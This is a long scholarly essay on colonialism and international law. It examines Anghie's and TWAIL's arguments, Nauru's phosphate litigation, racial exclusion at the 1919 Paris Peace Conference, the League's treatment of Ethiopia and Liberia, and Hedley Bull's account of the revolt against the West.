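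A private company had been mining phosphate for fertilizer on Nauru since 1907, when the island was under German rule. In 1919 Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed to take over the deposits and share the output. They bought out the company for £3.5 million and agreed that none of the three governments would interfere in running the business. The League confirmed their mandate in December 1920, with Australia as the administering power. The administrator was supposed to be the islanders' trustee, but he had no authority over the mining of their land.

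The three governments sold the phosphate to their own farmers at roughly the cost of producing it, well below the world price. Since royalties to the Nauruans were small, the islanders were in effect subsidizing Australian wheat. By the 1960s the mining had turned about a third of the island's phosphate land into a field of bare coral pinnacles. Australia offered to move the population to an island off Queensland. The Nauruans refused in 1964 because they wanted to remain a separate people with their own government. They became independent four years later.

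In 1989 Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice for breach of trust. Australia objected that the United Nations, which had taken over from the League, had ended the trusteeship without reserving any claim. It also argued that the case could not go ahead without Britain and New Zealand. In 1992 the court rejected these objections and decided to hear the main claim. Australia settled the following year for A$107 million, before the court ruled on whether it had broken its obligations.

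The first part of this history fits Anghie's thesis closely, because the language of tutelage disguised an arrangement for supplying cheap fertilizer. The lawsuit fits it less well, as the case of Banaba shows. Commissioners of the same three governments mined that island, some 300 kilometres to the east, for phosphate, but Britain held it as an ordinary colony. When the Banabans sued in London, a judge ruled in 1976 that the Crown owed them no trust that a court could enforce. The colonial promise to the Nauruans did little for them while Australia governed them, but the mandate and the trusteeship had made it an obligation, so Nauru could later go to an international court.

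### Whether sovereignty needed colonies

Few historians would now deny that colonialism influenced international law. Craven writes that talk of the law's colonial origins has moved from the radical fringe to the centre of the field, and he doubts that any area of the law was unaffected by this history. Some scholars, however, still treat the connection as almost incidental and regard the law as a product of rivalry among European powers.

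Craven finds an early example of this influence in the treaties of Tordesillas (1494) and Saragossa (1529), in which Spain and Portugal drew lines through oceans and lands they had hardly seen. In the second treaty, Spain gave up its claim to the Spice Islands for 350,000 ducats. The two crowns treated rule over distant peoples as property that one king could sell to another. Craven objects to accounts, including some critical ones, that treat the European state as complete in 1648, because ideas of the state were still changing while Europeans were building empires.

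None of this proves that the concept of sovereignty required colonies. Jean Bodin developed his theory of undivided sovereignty in the 1570s in response to the French wars of religion. He had to define a sovereign by contrast with people who were not sovereign, but they did not have to be colonized peoples. He could find plenty of examples in Europe, such as vassals, magistrates and princes who owed obedience to an emperor.

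Europeans could also have a law among their own sovereign states without denying legal standing to other peoples. Pitts describes eighteenth-century writers who believed that Europeans and non-Europeans shared legal obligations. None of these writers opposed empire as such, but they hoped that the obligations would restrain the abuse of European power.

Anghie can therefore say that colonial problems shaped the doctrine of recognition and the idea of legal personality. The stronger claim about sovereignty itself is unproven, but he may not need it, because a doctrine can take much of its content from a source even if it could have developed without that source.

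### Capitalism as the alternative explanation

Marxist scholars agree with Anghie that the law was imperial but think he puts too much weight on culture. The British Marxist China Miéville argues that the problem lies in the law's form. He builds on the Soviet jurist Evgeny Pashukanis, who thought that legal relations copy those of the market, where owners meet as formal equals to exchange goods. States also meet as formal equals with exclusive rights, but no court can enforce those rights among them, so the stronger side prevails by force. Miéville concludes that "colonialism is in the very form, the structure of international law itself", as Craven quotes him.

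On Miéville's theory, it hardly matters whether lawyers call a people civilized, backward or equal, because unequal states will exploit formal equality anyway. The theory helps to explain the unequal treaties, which were contracts in form. It does much less to explain why Belgium and Nauru fared so differently in 1920, since both were weak and lived in a world of commodity exchange. Miéville would have to point to differences in power and in the interests of the great powers, and then the legal form explains little.

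Tzouvala (2020), in *The Standard of Civilisation in the Nineteenth Century*, still considers culture but connects it to capitalism. She finds two patterns of argument in the work of the modern discipline's founders. In the "logic of improvement", any people could earn equal rights by adopting capitalist institutions. In the "logic of biology", lawyers used racial and other tropes that cast some peoples as permanently inferior. A government could therefore reform its courts and commercial law as Europeans demanded and still be told that its people were not ready for equal rights.

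Tzouvala explains better than Anghie why the standard of civilization emphasized property and trade so heavily. The case of Nauru also supports an economic reading, because the three governments went there for phosphate, not to improve the lives of its people. But economic interest does not explain why they accepted a trust, with annual reports to Geneva, when they could have annexed the island. To explain that, one must consider the political pressure on the victors in 1919 and the idea that advanced nations had duties to backward ones. Anghie also addresses economics, arguing that commerce was already central to Vitoria's law.

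### Does the law still reproduce the relation?

Anghie sees the colonial pattern repeated in the "good governance" programmes of the World Bank and the IMF. Officials set standards that they present as universal, find that a poor country falls short, and require reforms that bring it closer to Western practice. He complains that they seldom ask how much the world economy, or their own earlier advice, contributed to the country's poverty.

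The resemblance is real, but it is difficult to test. If every reform uncovers a new gap, both progress and failure confirm the theory. Chiam makes a related criticism. She notes that Anghie denies the law must always reproduce colonialism, but she thinks his own argument makes this hard to sustain, and she finds little in the book about how lawyers might escape the cycle. In *Let Us All Agree to Die a Little*, Modirzadeh (2023) extends the complaint to the whole movement, whose promise she considers unfulfilled.

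Lending to European governments provides one test. Britain had to cut public spending in return for an IMF loan in 1976. In 2010 Greece accepted far more intrusive conditions from the IMF and its European partners, covering pensions, wages and the sale of public assets. If creditors treat a European debtor this way, dependence on credit explains more than cultural difference does. Anghie could answer that officials developed these methods in the colonies and later used them more widely. He and his fellow editors suggest something similar in the *Handbook*, saying that TWAIL now sheds light on inequality everywhere. This may well be true, but it gives up part of the original thesis, since the distinction between European and non-European no longer determines who is treated this way.

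Other critics say Anghie portrays non-Europeans as too passive. Obiora (2006), in a review of *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, points out that Anghie calls for histories of resistance but mentions resistance only in passing. Arnulf Becker Lorca supplied much of the missing history in *Mestizo International Law* (2014), a study of lawyers from Latin America, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and elsewhere who trained in European law and used it for their own governments. Many of them welcomed positivism, the doctrine Anghie associates with exclusion, because if law depends on consent, a recognized state can refuse rules it dislikes.

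Latin American lawyers had some success in changing the rules. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo argued from the 1860s that foreigners should take their complaints to local courts rather than seek help from their own government's navy. In December 1902, during the blockade of Venezuela, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, said that no state should use force to collect public debts. In 1907 governments meeting at The Hague adopted a weaker version of this rule, which still permitted force against a debtor that refused arbitration. In 1933 the United States and the Latin American republics signed the Montevideo Convention, which lists a population, a territory, a government and the capacity for foreign relations as the criteria for statehood. It does not mention civilization, and it declares that a state exists politically whether or not others recognize it.

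These changes count against the idea that lawyers can only repeat the colonial pattern, but they do not show that the reformers had abandoned it. Tzouvala observes that lawyers on the edges of the European order adapted the idea of civilization to the interests of their own ruling classes. While Calvo was defending Argentina against Europeans, the Argentine army was conquering the indigenous peoples of Patagonia in the name of civilization. Anghie himself argues that postcolonial governments have often pursued a civilizing mission against their minorities.

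Recent TWAIL scholarship applies the thesis to new cases. In 2026 Manas Raj Singh argued in TWAILR, the movement's online review, that the American tariff dispute with India exposed coercion that had always been part of the rules-based order, rather than a breakdown of that order. This would be more persuasive if the United States had singled out former colonies, but it also raised tariffs on Switzerland and the European Union. The *Handbook* uses a better example, the Chagos Islands, which Britain separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. In 2024 Britain announced that it would cede sovereignty over the islands but that the military base on the largest one would stay. The *Handbook* describes the terms as contested and notes that the transfer leaves open what the displaced Chagossians want.

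They also acknowledge that most of the best-known TWAIL scholars trained or work in the global North. Wasiński and Labuda (2026) address a different gap in *Second World Approaches to International Law*, proposing a research programme on what lawyers miss when they divide the world into binaries. Poland, a European state on which the Allies imposed a minorities treaty in 1919, is an obvious candidate for such research.

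## Race as a boundary of membership

Tzouvala's logics of improvement and biology imply two different boundaries around international society. A polity could cross a boundary of civilization by reforming, but not a boundary of race. Bull and Watson can fairly describe exclusion as provisional if civilization decided who belonged. If race did, some peoples were permanently excluded, and Europeans who urged them to reform were misleading them.

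Gerrit Gong thought that the standard of civilization was colour-blind, "at least in theory". Amitav Acharya (2022), in *Race and racism in the founding of the modern world order*, replies that it can hardly be a coincidence that most of the countries Europeans judged deficient were non-white. These included China, which was quite able to honour treaties and protect property. This pattern fits a boundary based on either race or civilization, since most non-white polities also lacked the courts and legal codes that Europeans demanded. Cases where the two criteria conflict are more useful, such as a black state with European institutions or an Asian state that had already met the standard.

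### When colour began to matter

R. J. Vincent of the English School wrote the chapter on racial equality in Bull and Watson's volume. E-IR quotes his view that there was a "relative lack of colour consciousness among Europeans in earlier ages of expansion", and that Europe was responsible for "racializing the world" in the nineteenth century. Brownlie similarly thought that the lawyers' new approach to recognition accompanied a rise in racial theories. On this account, colour became important around the time that, according to Alexandrowicz, lawyers narrowed the law of nations to Europeans.

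The history of the kingdom of Kongo in central Africa supports Vincent's argument. In the sixteenth century its Christian kings wrote to the kings of Portugal as fellow monarchs. In 1608 a Kongolese ambassador reached Rome, where the pope visited him as he was dying.

Acharya looks instead to the Atlantic slave trade, which carried between ten and twelve million Africans to the Americas from 1500 to 1840. He sees a turning point in the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina of 1669, which John Locke helped draft. They gave every freeman absolute power over "his negro slaves", whatever the slaves' religion. Some Christians had argued against enslaving fellow Christians, so baptism had offered a possible way out of slavery until the Carolina rule removed it.

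Vincent and Acharya can both be right because they describe different relationships. Planters defined slaves by colour within their colonies while European governments still dealt with African and Asian rulers as rulers. In the nineteenth century colour also began to affect the standing of whole states, and Haiti is the earliest clear example.

### Haiti

The slaves of Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rebelled in 1791. Their army later defeated the troops Napoleon sent against it, and its leaders declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804. Most of the country's leaders spoke French and professed Catholicism, merchants from several countries traded there, and by 1826 it had a civil code modelled on Napoleon's.

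While France claimed the territory, other governments had a respectable legal reason to delay recognizing Haiti. France gave up the claim in 1825, when Charles X sent warships to Port-au-Prince with a decree that granted independence in return for 150 million francs to compensate the former colonists. Britain appointed a consul-general the following year.

The United States did not recognize Haiti until 1862. It had recognized Mexico and Colombia in 1822, long before Spain did, so it did not usually wait for the former ruler's consent. In 1826 Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri told the Senate that the United States could not receive black ambassadors from Haiti because the slave states could not let their slaves see the rewards of a successful revolt. Congress approved recognition of Haiti and of Liberia, a republic founded by black American settlers, only after most southern members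 had left to join the Confederacy. Britain had recognized Liberia in 1848, a year after its independence.

Race therefore counted for more than civilization in Washington, but the British cases show that members of international society did not all apply the same boundary. Benton also had a strategic motive, since slaveholders feared for their property and their lives. But they had this fear only because American slavery was defined by colour, so the strategic explanation also depends on race.

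### White men's countries

In *Drawing the Global Colour Line* (2008), the Australian historians Marilyn Lake and Henry Reynolds trace how politicians in Australia, New Zealand, Canada, South Africa and the United States copied one another's laws for excluding people by race. These politicians thought of their lands as "white men's countries". In 1890 Mississippi adopted a literacy test that kept black citizens from voting without mentioning colour. In 1897 Natal, a British colony in southern Africa, began to require immigrants to fill in a form in a European language, mainly to keep out Indians. Joseph Chamberlain, the British colonial secretary, recommended this method to the Australian colonies because it avoided an open insult to Japan and to the Crown's Indian subjects.

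The new Australian federation passed its own version in 1901. An officer could dictate fifty words in any European language, so he could fail a Japanese immigrant with excellent English by choosing another language. Trade unions had an economic reason to support the law, since employers had brought in low-paid workers from Asia and the Pacific. But officers rarely gave the test to poor Europeans, who would also have worked for low wages.

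Japan's consul in Sydney, Eitaki Hisakichi, protested that the law put the Japanese on the same level as Pacific Islanders and Indians, whose civilization he considered much lower. He did not object to ranking peoples, only to ranking them by colour. Alfred Deakin, the Australian attorney-general, told parliament that the Japanese were dangerous because of their good qualities, such as energy and endurance. If civilization had been the test, these qualities would have counted in their favour.

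However, Lake and Reynolds's evidence is mostly about who could settle in a country, and few Australians denied that Japan was a sovereign state. The Paris Peace Conference showed more clearly whether racial exclusion also affected relations between states.

### Japan's proposal of 1919

By 1919 Japan had long since met the standard of civilization. It had allied itself with Britain, defeated Russia and, as Suzuki describes, begun to acquire an empire. It was one of the five great powers at the Paris Peace Conference and had two seats on the commission that drafted the covenant of the League of Nations.

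On 13 February Japan's chief delegate on the commission, Baron Makino Nobuaki, proposed an addition to the article on religious freedom. Members of the League would agree to give one another's nationals equal treatment as soon as possible, making "no distinction, either in law or in fact", on grounds of race or nationality. The commission rejected this, and on 11 April the Japanese asked only for a phrase in the preamble endorsing "the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals". This much weaker proposal contained no definite obligation and no longer used the word "race".

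M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* summarizes the debate from the commission's minutes. Lord Robert Cecil, for Britain, argued that the phrase would either be too vague to have any effect or cause serious controversy and invite interference in members' domestic affairs. He added that Japan's permanent seat on the League's council already made it equal to the other great powers. President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, said that the covenant already recognized the equality of states. Both men answered a claim about Japan's rank as a state, but the Japanese were also asking how other governments would treat Japanese people.

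Eleven of the seventeen delegates present voted for the amendment. Japan, France and Italy cast two votes each, and Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia cast one each. The British and American delegates did not vote for it, and the president did not ask for votes against. He ruled that the amendment had failed because it faced strong opposition and a matter of this kind needed unanimity. Ferdinand Larnaude of France pointed out that a majority had voted in favour. Florence Wilson says the amendment lost "seventeen to eleven", which is impossible because the commission had only nineteen members. She probably mistook the number of delegates present for the number of votes against.

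The commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority vote only the day before. The Ashburton Guardian's *Peace Conference* (1919) reported from Paris that French newspapers had seized on this, and that *Le Matin* had complained that the Americans accepted majorities only when it suited them. According to the American radio station KWIT (2019), the president had let several other matters pass without unanimity, but Florence Wilson describes the choice of Geneva as the commission's only majority decision. The president had some grounds for treating a principle in the preamble differently from the choice of a city. But his ruling also let a government worried about its immigration laws block a principle that most delegates supported.

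The most determined opponent was the Australian prime minister, William Morris Hughes, who did not sit on the commission. According to the news report *Japan and the Peace League*, an Australian delegate had already said in March that the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire, could not possibly agree to equal treatment for all nationalities. Hughes argued that the conference should reject the proposal if it meant something and had no reason to include it if it meant nothing. Robert Borden of Canada and Jan Smuts of South Africa persuaded him to accept a clause with a statement that it did not affect immigration, but the Japanese refused.

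The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had to choose between offending an ally and dividing his own delegation. Naoko Shimazu (1995) concludes in *The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* that Britain opposed the proposal because it seemed to mean free immigration of non-white people into the Dominions. The Americans showed some support at first but joined the British in mid-March. She attributes the president's ruling mainly to his determination to create the League, even if that meant sacrificing almost anything else. On 28 April Makino reviewed the attempt in a speech to the full conference and let the covenant pass without forcing a vote.

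### What Japan wanted

Most scholarship before Shimazu attributed the proposal to Japanese concerns about immigration. The Japanese government had good reason to complain about the treatment of immigrants. In 1913, for example, California had barred Asian immigrants from owning farmland. Yet Makino told a reporter in early April, in an interview printed as *Wants of Japan*, that Japan did not want to impose its labourers on other countries. If that was true, Japan should have had little to lose by accepting the statement that Hughes wanted, but Makino and his colleague Chinda Sutemi refused it.

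Their refusal is easier to understand if the main issue was Japan's status as a great power. An exemption for immigration would have written into the League's founding document that other members could go on treating Japanese people as inferior. The Association for Asian Studies' *Japanese Exclusion and the American Labor Movement 1900 to 1924* also describes the issue as largely symbolic for Japan's leaders, who minded the racist language of the immigration debates more than the terms of the laws. Prime Minister Hara Takashi also had a domestic motive, because many Japanese distrusted the League and he needed to show them that Japan would be an equal member. Some American delegates suspected that the Japanese had invented the proposal only to trade it for Germany's former rights in the Chinese province of Shandong.

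Writers on international society have usually preferred a third explanation, that Japan was asking for universal racial equality. Shimazu criticizes one example, a passage in Vincent's chapter which says that the principle might have been taken to cover "all men, yellow and even black, as well as white", and that the powers could not accept it for this reason. Shimazu finds that Japan did not originally intend anything so broad. The February text supports her reading, since it covered only foreigners who were nationals of another member state and so would not have protected black Americans in the United States.

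It would not have helped Koreans either, whom Japan had ruled since 1910 and counted as its own nationals. On 1 March 1919, between the commission's two decisions, Koreans in Seoul declared independence. Demonstrations spread across the country, and Japanese soldiers and police killed at least hundreds of people. On 15 April, four days after the vote in Paris, soldiers shut about thirty villagers in a church at Jeam-ri and set fire to it. Koreans who travelled to Paris found that self-determination did not extend to Japan's colonies, as New World Encyclopedia's *Paris Peace Conference, 1919* notes.

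This record makes it hard to believe that the Japanese government was acting from a general belief in racial equality. But hypocrisy alone does not show what a proposal means, since President Wilson preached self-determination while his marines occupied Haiti. The proposal's limited wording is better evidence that the government was not acting from such a belief.

Others still understood Japan's proposal as a universal principle. The French delegates defended it as one, though they risked little by doing so. William Monroe Trotter, a black newspaper editor from Boston whom the American government had refused a passport, got to France by working as a ship's cook. He arrived after the vote and petitioned the conference to include racial equality in the settlement. Vincent was wrong about Japan's intentions but right that the powers feared what the principle might come to mean in their own countries.

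### The equality of states and of peoples

Senator Gilbert Hitchcock, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave the plainest American answer to Makino. Newspapers reported it under the headline *Aggressive Japan*. He argued that Japan already had equal treatment in international matters, that the United States discriminated by race only at home, where it had to preserve "race purity", and that Japan was free to do the same.

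The Supreme Court applied this distinction in 1922. Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, had lived in the United States for twenty years and applied for citizenship. The law allowed only white people and people of African birth or descent to naturalize. The judges accepted that Ozawa's character and education made him well qualified for citizenship, but unanimously rejected his application because he was not white. In 1924 Congress barred most immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, which ended nearly all immigration from Japan.

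Japan had therefore crossed the boundary of civilization as a state, but its people still faced a boundary of race abroad. The English School's concept of membership covers the first fact but easily misses the second, because it is about the rights of states. Shimazu makes a similar criticism of Wight and Bull's criteria for a great power: military strength, wide interests, recognition by others and a share in managing the system. Japan met these criteria in 1919, at least on paper, yet its leaders still did not feel secure in their rank. She thinks the criteria may be too Eurocentric because they leave out race, which mattered a great deal to the only non-white great power.

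### Ethiopia and Liberia in the League

The newspaper report *Revised Compact of Nations' League*, printed in April 1919, lists Haiti and Liberia among the League's original members. Colour thus no longer barred a state from formal membership. Ethiopia, which had defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, was neither among the original members nor among the states invited to join later.

The political theorist Adom Getachew argues in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) that the League integrated Ethiopia and Liberia on unequal terms, with burdensome obligations and limited rights. Other members could treat the two states' failings as evidence that black people were unfit to govern themselves. Her account applies the critics' idea of stratification to states that were already members.

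Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923, after promising to observe international agreements on slavery and the arms trade and to give the League information about slavery in its territory. In 1930 an international commission found that Liberian officials had helped send forced labourers to plantations on the Spanish island of Fernando Po. Liberia's president and vice-president resigned. The League then drew up a plan to put foreign advisers in charge of much of Liberia's administration, but the Liberian government resisted and the League withdrew the plan in 1934.

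The abuses were real, and the victims were Africans whom their own governments had failed to protect. But France was using forced labour at the same time to build a railway in its Congo colony. Many thousands of workers died, and nobody suggested that this disqualified the French from governing themselves. Getachew's argument is strongest on this double standard. When Italy was preparing to invade Ethiopia again in 1935, it sent the League a long memorandum on Ethiopian slavery and disorder, arguing that Ethiopia had never deserved admission.

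Some white League members also had conditional sovereignty. Albania and the Baltic states made promises about their minorities when they joined, and a League commissioner controlled Austria's budget from 1922 to 1926. Liberia's weakness therefore explains part of how it was treated. Race helps explain why critics moved so readily from criticizing Liberia's government to questioning whether its people were fit for independence, as they did not do with Austrians over Austria's debts.

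Strategic interest better explains the League's failure to save Ethiopia than race does. League members condemned the invasion and imposed sanctions, but left out oil because Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany. Three years later, the two governments agreed at Munich to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

### Racism or power

Acharya makes a broader claim than Getachew. He argues that Europeans combined empire, slavery and racism in a way that earlier empires had not, and that racism was a foundation of both the European world order and the American one that followed it. Much of his evidence is about the people who wrote on international relations. The first American journal of international affairs appeared in 1910 as the *Journal of Race Development*. It became the *Journal of International Relations* in 1919 and was later absorbed into *Foreign Affairs*. Alfred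 Zimmern, who held the first university chair in international politics, considered Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 the most important event of his lifetime, because a non-white people had beaten a white one.

Acharya's list of racist thinkers also includes Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, who drew different boundaries. Kant ranked the races by natural talent and put white people at the top. Mill thought Indians could have independence once they had adopted European ways. The difference matters for the expansion thesis, which depends on Mill's position, but it mattered less to Indians at the time because British officials would decide when they were ready for independence.

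Acharya reports the view that President Wilson's 1919 ruling was pragmatic, meant to calm the American west coast and hold the conference together. He replies that Wilson was also a racist who tolerated segregation in the federal civil service. Both can be true. The ruling would have served a racial purpose even if Wilson had felt no prejudice, because the opposition he was trying to calm was defending racial exclusion.

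A realist would object that strong states dominate weak ones whatever their people's race, and that race is only an excuse. The partitions of Poland support this, and so does Britain's war of 1899–1902 against the two Boer republics in southern Africa, whose white citizens were mostly of Dutch descent. The British wanted control of the region and its gold. They burned farms and held civilians in camps, where more than 20,000 Boers and many thousands of black Africans died.

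The aftermath is harder to explain by power, although a realist could say that the Boers had proved expensive to hold down. Britain restored self-government to the defeated Boers within five years, and in 1910 it let them join the other white settlers in governing a united South Africa, where most black people could not vote. Jan Smuts, who had commanded Boer troops against the British, served with Cecil on the League commission in 1919. The British treated the settlers as the people whose consent they needed, even though black Africans outnumbered white people by about three to one and some had rebelled in Natal in 1906.

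The realist has a better case on alliances. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 to contain Russia, a white Christian empire, and Australia benefited from the alliance. When the first Australian and New Zealand troops crossed the Indian Ocean in 1914, the Japanese cruiser *Ibuki* helped escort them. The White Australia policy still barred the ship's crew from settling in Australia.

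## Bull's account of the revolt against the West

Hedley Bull grew up in Sydney while the White Australia policy was in force. His widow recalls, in Bell and Thatcher's *Remembering Hedley* (2008), that he took a university course there on "The Expansion of Europe", which treated the rest of the world as becoming part of the European empires. His chapter in the 1984 volume, "The Revolt against the West", describes how that process was reversed. He concedes much of what the critics say about the old order and gives the people who lived under it much of the credit for ending it.

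By the First World War, Bull writes, international society already covered the world, but Western governments dominated it. They had made most of its rules through custom or treaties among themselves, and the peoples of Asia, Africa and Oceania had never agreed to them. He adds that the rules were also "in substantial measure" made for the Western powers. A treaty signed under duress was valid, so China could not disown the Treaty of Nanjing on the ground that British warships had forced it to sign. Any state could lawfully go to war, but this right was of little use without a modern army. The law also protected existing sovereigns and gave colonized peoples no right to govern themselves.

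Anghie could agree with nearly all of this, but Bull had more faith that a new majority of states could correct the rules. Besides the European colonial powers, Bull counted the United States, Russia and the Latin American republics among the beneficiaries of Western dominance, because all of them had grown by subjugating indigenous peoples.

### Five struggles

Bull divided the revolt into five overlapping struggles. One was the struggle for equal sovereignty by states that had kept their independence but not their full rights. The Ottoman government, for example, renounced foreign consular jurisdiction in 1914, but the victorious Allies reimposed it in the Treaty of Sèvres in 1920. Mustafa Kemal's army then defeated the Greeks and made Sèvres unenforceable, and Turkey got rid of the jurisdiction in the Treaty of Lausanne in 1923. The Turks promised to employ some European legal advisers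 for a few years, but they owed the change mainly to their army, not to Allied approval of their courts.

Colonized peoples fought for independence. Indonesian nationalists declared it in August 1945, two days after Japan announced its surrender. The Dutch sent an army to recover the islands and launched two large offensives, in 1947 and 1948. They took the main towns but could not end the guerrilla war, and the United States threatened to cut off Dutch reconstruction aid. In December 1949 the Dutch gave up everything except western New Guinea.

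One of Bull's examples of the struggle for racial equality is South Africa's departure from the Commonwealth, which he calls a virtual expulsion. When South Africa became a republic in 1961, it needed the other members' consent to stay. Its prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, withdrew the request for consent after African, Asian and Canadian leaders attacked apartheid. The Dominions had been strong enough in 1919 to stop Japan's proposal on racial equality, but by 1961 one of them had to leave the Commonwealth over its racial laws.

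Bull traced the struggle for economic justice back to Latin American resistance to foreign debt collectors and to Mexico's seizure of its foreign-owned oil industry. President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalized the industry in 1938, after the companies defied a court ruling on wages. The companies organized a boycott, so Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy. With war approaching, the American government put good relations with Mexico ahead of recovering the wells and settled for compensation.

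Bull used "cultural liberation" to mean the effort to throw off the West's intellectual authority. He mentions Islamic fundamentalism and Hindu and Sikh traditionalism in India. The Islamic Republic founded in Iran in 1979 is a clear example, because its leaders rejected the language that earlier rebels had borrowed from the West. In the early 1980s its representative at the United Nations said that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a secular version of the Judaeo-Christian tradition and that Muslims could not follow it.

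### Why the old order fell

Bull also gave five causes of the revolt, beginning with a "psychological or spiritual awakening". Small groups of Western-educated people, and later whole populations, stopped seeing Western rule as a fact of nature. The word "awakening" is misleading if it suggests that nobody had resisted before, since Prince Diponegoro had fought the Dutch on Java for five years in the 1820s. But the later rebels wanted to capture the colonial state rather than restore what came before it, and they organized across borders. Basu Mellish describes a 1927 congress in Brussels, organized by a German communist with Soviet support, where Jawaharlal Nehru met Mohammed Hatta of Indonesia and Messali Hadj of Algeria.

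Bull thought that Western governments had also lost some of the will to rule. The First World War damaged their confidence, the Second left them weak, and fewer people believed that colonies were profitable. Basu Mellish objects that Bull understates how hard Britain and France fought to keep their empires. This is unfair, at least to the 1984 chapter, where Bull says it would be wrong to think the Western powers offered little resistance. He argued that defeats in places such as Indonesia and Algeria broke their will, and that only then could other colonies negotiate a friendly independence. Watson's version was more flattering to Europeans. Hall (2012), in *Dilemmas of Decline*, quotes Watson's view that they withdrew because they had come to think empire was morally wrong.

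Portugal's empire is a useful test of both men's accounts. The Portuguese dictatorship had few doubts about empire and held Angola and Mozambique for more than a decade after most of Africa was free. Guerrilla wars wore out its army, whose officers overthrew the government in April 1974, and both colonies were independent by the end of 1975. Portugal's will to rule evidently delayed independence, but, as Bull said, it took a war to break that will.

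Another cause was the rise of the Soviet Union. Bull thought it mattered less for its aid, which never matched the West's, than as a centre of power outside the Western alliance. He knew that Stalin had stopped supporting anti-imperialist movements when he needed Britain as an ally, and that Russians had themselves conquered non-European peoples. Bull listed the wider equilibrium of power, which also included China, Japan and Western Europe, as a separate cause.

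Finally, Third World states changed the legal and moral climate by outvoting the West in the UN General Assembly. They had what Bull called "the prestige of numbers", because they could claim to speak for most of the world's people. E-IR's *Another Revolt Against the West?* infers from this that an institution's legitimacy depends partly on how representative it is, and contrasts the Assembly with the Security Council, where India has no permanent seat.

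### Rivalry among the powers

Weak states do not always profit when strong ones quarrel. Bull pointed out that European rivals had often kept a common front towards the non-European world, or at least a common framework for competing in it. The papacy tried to contain the rivalry between Spain and Portugal, and in 1559 France and Spain made peace on the understanding that fighting in the New World would not disturb Europe.

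His most striking example is the intervention in China in 1900. The Boxers, a movement of northern villagers, attacked missionaries and Chinese Christians. With the support of the empress dowager Cixi, they and imperial troops besieged the foreign legations in Beijing. Eight powers sent troops: Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy, the United States and Japan. In July the Chinese court tried to divide them by appealing separately to Russia, Britain and Japan. It asked Japan for Asian unity against the West, but Japan supplied the largest contingent of the force that relieved the legations. The powers took the city in August, and a German field marshal later took command. In 1901 they imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels, nine hundred times what China had paid Japan after the Taiwan expedition.

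The eight powers did not trust one another. Russia used the crisis to occupy Manchuria, and Japan went to war with it in 1904. Their relationship was closer to a framework for competition than to a common front, and Persia shows how such a framework could harm a weak state. Persian governments had long played Britain and Russia off against each other. In 1907 the two powers, both worried about Germany, divided the country into spheres of influence without consulting it. In 1911 Russia sent troops to force Persia to dismiss Morgan Shuster, an American it had hired to reform its finances, and Britain acquiesced.

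Even governments at war with one another could take a common position. When the Ottomans announced the end of consular jurisdiction in September 1914, the British, French and Russian ambassadors in Constantinople protested, as did the German and Austro-Hungarian ambassadors, although the two sides' armies had been fighting each other for a month.

Bull argues that the divisions among the advanced powers were much deeper after 1945. As a result, the North Atlantic states and the Soviet Union checked each other's interventions in the Third World, and a weak state could combine with one major power against another. Bull does not explain exactly what makes a division deep. His examples suggest that the rivals of 1900 disagreed about their shares but agreed that outsiders should not set the terms. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about the terms, so each had a reason to court a state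 that was defying the other.

The Suez crisis fits Bull's account well. In July 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew an offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan dam, and President Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal Company. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. The American government did not want to drive Arab states towards Moscow, and refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to leave. The Soviet Union later helped pay for the dam. India benefited without a crisis, obtaining help in the 1950s with one steelworks from the Soviet Union, another from West Germany and a third from Britain.

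Other countries fared much worse. British and American intelligence services helped overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, two years after Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. American officials feared that Iran would otherwise turn communist. In 1962 fourteen governments, including both superpowers, signed an agreement on the neutrality of Laos. North Vietnam and the United States both violated it, and by 1973 American aircraft had dropped about two million tons of bombs on the country. In both cases, rivalry between the blocs encouraged intervention. Bull recognized this danger, writing that the two sides kept war out of their own area while "exporting their military conflicts to the periphery". His claim that the division between the blocs checked intervention holds much better for open conquest than for coups and proxy wars.

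Division among the great powers also helps only those who can use it. In the 1880s, European governments annexed African territory faster because each wanted to forestall its rivals. By the 1950s, nationalists in Asia and Africa had mass movements, diplomats and often armies, so they could bargain with a patron and make annexation too difficult. Bull listed their political awakening first and treated the equilibrium of power as an aid to them.

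### Resolution 1514

Seventeen countries joined the United Nations in 1960, sixteen of them African. That autumn the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to New York and proposed a declaration against colonialism. African and Asian governments wrote their own version, which the General Assembly adopted on 14 December as Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples. The vote was 89 to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal, South Africa and the United States.

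The declaration, Resolution 1514, gave all peoples a right to self-determination and said that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Formally, this abolished the standard of civilization as a test for independence. The Assembly's vote alone was not binding. *The UN Special Committee on Decolonization* notes that the legal force of such a resolution depends on its wording, the vote, what governments said when they adopted it, and what states did afterwards. Resolution 1514 has done well by these measures, and in 2019 the International Court of Justice relied on it as a statement of customary law in its Chagos Islands opinion.

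Basu Mellish argues that the resolution extended sovereignty to new holders without changing its meaning. Colonial governments had recognized sovereign states, but the resolution referred to the sovereign rights of *peoples*, which implied that a colonized people already had rights that its rulers were violating. This is close to the older claim of re-admission. The new states also wanted the traditional protections of sovereignty, above all non-interference, in the strictest form they could get.

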